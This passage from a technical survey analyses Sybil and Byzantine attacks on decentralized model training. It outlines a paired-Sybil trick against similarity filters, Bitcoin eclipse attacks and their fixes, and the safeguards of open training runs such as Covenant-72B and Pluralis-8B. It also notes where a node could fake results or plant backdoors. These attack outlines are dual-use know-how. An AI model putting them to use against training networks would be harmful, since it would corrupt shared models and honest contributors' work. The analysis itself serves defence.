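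Even with honest histories, an attacker can vary the models with little extra computation. Let w be the harmful model and v a vector at right angles to it, 30% as long. One Sybil sends w + v and another sends w − v. These two models have a cosine similarity of 0.83, but a node that weights them equally still receives w on average. The attacker trains only one model, so limited computing power does not prevent this. The attacker must use the same v in every round, because random changes would largely cancel out in the histories.

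The honest nodes may then look more suspicious than the Sybils. In the CIFAR-10 experiments with DissDL, the average similarity between an honest model and the average of all models was about 0.98 or higher, even though the nodes had very different data. Similarity may differ in other networks, but a Sybil's model only has to be less similar to its accomplice's model than honest models are to one another.

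Combining SybilWall with BALANCE would restrict this attack but not rule it out. If w is very close to the victim's own model, both Sybils can stay roughly within BALANCE's starting limit of 30%. By the end of training, the limit has fallen to 11%, so v must be shorter. This raises the similarity between the Sybils to about 0.98, roughly the same as the similarity between honest nodes.

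## Observations from networks in operation

In the experiments described so far, researchers supplied both the honest nodes and the attackers. Bitcoin provides evidence from a network in public use, where nodes choose their own neighbours from lists that strangers help to fill. Open training runs over the internet are newer, and most give nodes little control over their choice of neighbours.

### How attackers could fill a Bitcoin node's tables

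The main study of this problem is *Eclipse Attacks on Bitcoin's Peer-to-Peer Network* (Heilman, Kendler, Zohar and Goldberg, 2015). Heilman later explained the attack in *Bitcoin network partitioning & network-level privacy attacks* (2019). A Bitcoin node opened eight outgoing connections to peers it picked itself and accepted up to 117 incoming ones. It kept addresses it had only heard of in a "new" table and addresses it had connected to in a "tried" table.

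The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker filled both tables with its own addresses and with useless ones. This was easy for the "new" table, because the node did not test those addresses.
2. It waited for the node to restart, for instance to install a security update, or crashed it if the owner had not installed the update.
3. The node lost its old connections and drew eight new peers from the tables, all of them the attacker's.
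4. The attacker also took every incoming connection, which at that time a single address could do.

In the attacker's worst case, a botnet with 4,600 addresses could eclipse a node with more than 85% probability, and 400 addresses were enough to eclipse the team's own live nodes. The team used unallocated addresses behind a firewall to keep the false entries from spreading to other people's nodes.

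### The changes to Bitcoin

*Analysing Attacks on Blockchain Systems in a Layer-based Approach* (2024) lists five countermeasures that Bitcoin adopted. Nodes now pick addresses at random instead of preferring recent contacts. Each address has a fixed place in the "tried" table, so an attacker gains nothing by submitting it repeatedly. The tables are larger. Every two minutes, a node opens a short "feeler" connection to an address in the "new" table and moves the address to "tried" if it answers. Before replacing an address in "tried", a node checks whether it still answers and keeps it if so.

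Heilman estimated that an attacker would need around 9,000 addresses against a node with the last two defences. He calculated this with a simplified model before Bitcoin deployed the defences, and in 2019 he still wanted somebody to test the estimate on the real network. The defences also depend on the node having collected honest addresses before the attacker arrives.

A new Bitcoin node has no peer addresses, so it asks a few servers whose names come with the software. Honest servers returned about 160 addresses each, but Heilman found that a malicious one could return about 4,000. If five honest servers and one malicious server answered, the malicious one would supply 83% of the node's list. Bitcoin now accepts at most 256 addresses per server, which would reduce that share to 24%.

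Later changes to Bitcoin are aimed at attacks that exploit a node's restart or the attacker's choice of addresses. According to Bitcoin Core Academy's *P2P attacks*, nodes open two extra outgoing connections that carry only blocks, which makes the network's links harder to map, and after a restart they reconnect to peers called "anchors". Bitcoin Optech's *Eclipse attacks* describes a change that lets nodes spread their connections over different network operators instead of different address ranges.

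### Eclipses since then

Heilman also describes an apparently unintended eclipse on the live network. Around 2014 or 2015, the blockchain-analysis company Chainalysis ran many nodes, presumably to observe traffic. It kept them all in one range of addresses, because Bitcoin's standard software opens at most one outgoing connection to any such range. But some wallet programs lacked this rule and opened only three outgoing connections. All three went to Chainalysis, whose nodes did not pass on the wallets' transactions. The maintainer of one wallet told Heilman that the wallet had stopped working for a month, until the developers blocked the addresses.

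More recent attacks interfere with the connections themselves. *Eclipsing Bitcoin Nodes with BGP Interception Attacks* (cedarctic, 2025) describes an attack that eclipsed the author's own node in an isolated environment by diverting its internet traffic through the attacker. *Security Analysis of Bitcoin's V2 Transport Protocol* (Ndolo and Tschorsch, 2026) shows how to eclipse a node despite the encryption that Bitcoin has used by default since 2024. An attacker who controls part of the network path sends a second copy of an encrypted message. The receiver cannot decrypt the same message twice, so it treats the copy as an error and closes the connection. The attacker then gradually takes over the freed connection slots. In a testbed, this eclipsed a node in less than a day. The other major peer-to-peer networks that Ndolo and Tschorsch reviewed also close connections after such errors, so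 a training network built on similar software could have the same weakness.

Attacks on address lists also persist. *Are Unreachable Nodes Truly Safe?* (2026) describes an attack on nodes in Monero, another cryptocurrency, that accept no incoming connections. The attacker poisons the address lists kept by reachable nodes and by the target. *Eclipse Attacks on Ethereum's Peer-to-Peer Network* (2026) claims the first practical eclipse attack on that network since Ethereum replaced mining in 2022.

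In October 2025, Bitcoin node operators reported that a single group of nodes held two, three or four of their nodes' outgoing connections (*Many connections to bitproject.io nodes?*, 2025). Nobody showed that the group was malicious. A Bitcoin node now has ten outgoing connections, and four malicious neighbours out of ten would be twice the share that Gaucher and colleagues' clipping rule, CS₊, is guaranteed to withstand even when every node is linked to every other.

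### What carries over to learning

A learning node that discovers peers through other nodes faces the same problem of untested addresses. Bitcoin's "tried" table resembles the history in GRANITE, Belal and colleagues' system, since both help only if honest nodes' identifiers get in. But the table fills slowly. At one feeler connection every two minutes, testing 1,000 addresses takes about 33 hours. That is short for a Bitcoin node that runs for months, but some training runs would end sooner.

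The two kinds of node also need different things from their neighbours. A Bitcoin node checks every block against fixed rules, and *Attacking Bitcoin* (2022) points out that even an eclipsed node never accepts an invalid one. An attacker can still hide valid blocks from the node, and so persuade a merchant to accept coins that the attacker has already spent elsewhere. One honest neighbour is enough to reveal the missing blocks, and the node then switches to the chain with the most computing work behind it.

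A learner cannot test a model as easily and conclusively, so it needs an honest majority. The table shows how much harder this is to get if a node draws ten peers at random from a list that an attacker has partly filled. In the last column, the node's own model counts as honest.

| Attacker's share of the list | At least one honest peer | Honest majority among 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | over 99.9% | 95% |
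| 50% | 99.9% | 62% |
| 80% | 89% | 3% |
| 90% | 65% | 0.2% |

A learner that regains honest neighbours also still has its damaged model, whereas a Bitcoin node simply switches chains.

### Volunteer runs and random checks

Hivemind is a software library for training models on volunteers' computers. Its nodes find one another through a distributed hash table, a directory split among the participants, and use it to form groups that average their results. *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations* (Diskin and colleagues, 2021) reported a language-model run with 40 participants. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) counts this work among those that relied on approved contributors, so not everyone could join, although the nodes could organise their own groups.

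*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021), by Gorbunov and colleagues, proposes a way to train with untrusted peers. Every peer can contact every other and has access to all the training data, and all peers average their gradients together, so attackers have no neighbour selection to exploit. After each step, the peers jointly generate random numbers, which they use to choose validators and assign each one a peer to check. The validator repeats that peer's calculation on the same data. If the results differ, the peers can identify the cheating peer and ban it.

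Suppose that ten of 100 peers are Byzantine and five validators check peers after each step. A peer that cheats at every step has about a 4.5% chance per step of being checked by an honest validator, and so a 99% chance of being caught within 100 steps. A peer that cheats only once will probably escape, so the method also limits how much any one fault can change the average.

Repeating a calculation is the closest equivalent in training to verifying a block, but it takes as much computation as the original work. It also requires shared data, so it cannot check nodes that keep their data private, as in the decentralized learning discussed above.

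### Covenant-72B: a validator chooses

Lidin and colleagues trained a language model with 72 billion parameters in a run that anyone with suitable hardware could join. Each peer needed at least eight high-end graphics processors. In every round, a peer took 30 training steps on data assigned to it and uploaded the compressed change in its model to online storage. The peers coordinated through a blockchain, but a validator alone chose which updates to use, up to 20 per round. All peers then downloaded the selected updates and applied their average.

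The validator used a scoring system called Gauntlet, which *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) had tested on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. It combines several checks:

- For a sample of peers, the validator measures the model's loss on a little data before and after applying the peer's update.
- It compares the improvement on the peer's assigned data with the improvement on other data. A peer whose update helps more on the other data gets a negative score, since it may have copied somebody else's work.
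- It runs quick checks on every peer, for instance that its model is in step with the others.
- It keeps a ranking over time, so a single noisy test does not decide a peer's place.

The system also rescales updates relative to their median length, so that nobody can dominate the average by sending a very large one.

These checks are stronger than the loss tests that nodes ran alone in the experiments described above, because the validator knows which data each peer should have used. But the loss measurement has the same weakness against backdoors. A peer could also build up a good ranking and then misbehave in a round when the validator does not test its loss.

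On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round and the validator used 16.9. Lidin and colleagues say it left out updates that failed checks, were of low quality or looked copied, and the limit of 20 excluded others. They do not count attacks separately. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B. So no peer ruined the model, although MMLU could not reveal a backdoor.

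### Pluralis-8B: choosing by speed

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of Pluralis-8B, which comes closer to letting nodes choose their own neighbours. From May to June 2026, 330 contributor nodes helped train the model, which has 8.6 billion parameters. The company Pluralis divided the model into seven consecutive stages. Each worker held a copy of one stage, and programs called trainers sent each piece of data through one worker per stage.

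A trainer chose workers by load and measured speed, without checking the quality of their answers. A worker that made up results instead of calculating them could therefore look fast and attract more work. Trainers temporarily banned workers that failed to process data, but a wrong answer that arrives on time is harder to notice.

Workers could not choose which peers they averaged their parameters with. Every 20 steps, all workers on a stage registered in a distributed hash table (DHT), and those whose entries appeared within 40 seconds formed the group. Only nodes run by Pluralis calculated the averages. They used a mean weighted by the number of training examples each worker had processed, so one worker that sent extreme parameters could have shifted the result a long way.

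The main protection was screening workers before they joined. A central service called the Authorizer admitted nodes, assigned them to stages and checked that they ran unmodified software. It gave each node a signed credential that expired unless the service renewed it, which let the operator exclude a known offender. If an attacker had got past the software check, however, its contributions would only have been averaged with the other workers' using a plain mean.

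Avraham and colleagues recorded 669 joins and 607 departures by contributors, counting those that returned. When a large group left at once around step 40,000, the training loss was disturbed but recovered within a few thousand steps. The Authorizer rejected 99.98% of 3.3 million requests to join. It rejected 89% of these because the run was full and 10.5% because the requests were malformed. Other causes, such as outdated or modified software, unreachable nodes and invalid access tokens, made up less than 0.5%. The figures do not show whether any of the rejected requests were attempted attacks.

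Operations on the DHT took nine to ten times as long after contributors joined, partly because slow contributors stored some of the entries. A worker whose entry appears too late misses that round of averaging. This rarely happened, and the groups on contributor-run stages were only a few workers short. But a Byzantine node that stores other workers' entries could delay them to keep honest workers out of the average.

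### No recorded attack on neighbour choice

A search of arXiv for permissionless training runs found no record of an attack on neighbour choice in a live run. The search did not cover incident reports, so such a record may exist elsewhere. Its absence from these papers is also only weak evidence of safety, because neither Covenant-72B nor Pluralis-8B tested what happens when nodes freely choose whose models to average. In Covenant-72B a validator made the selection, and in Pluralis-8B contributors could join only through the Authorizer.
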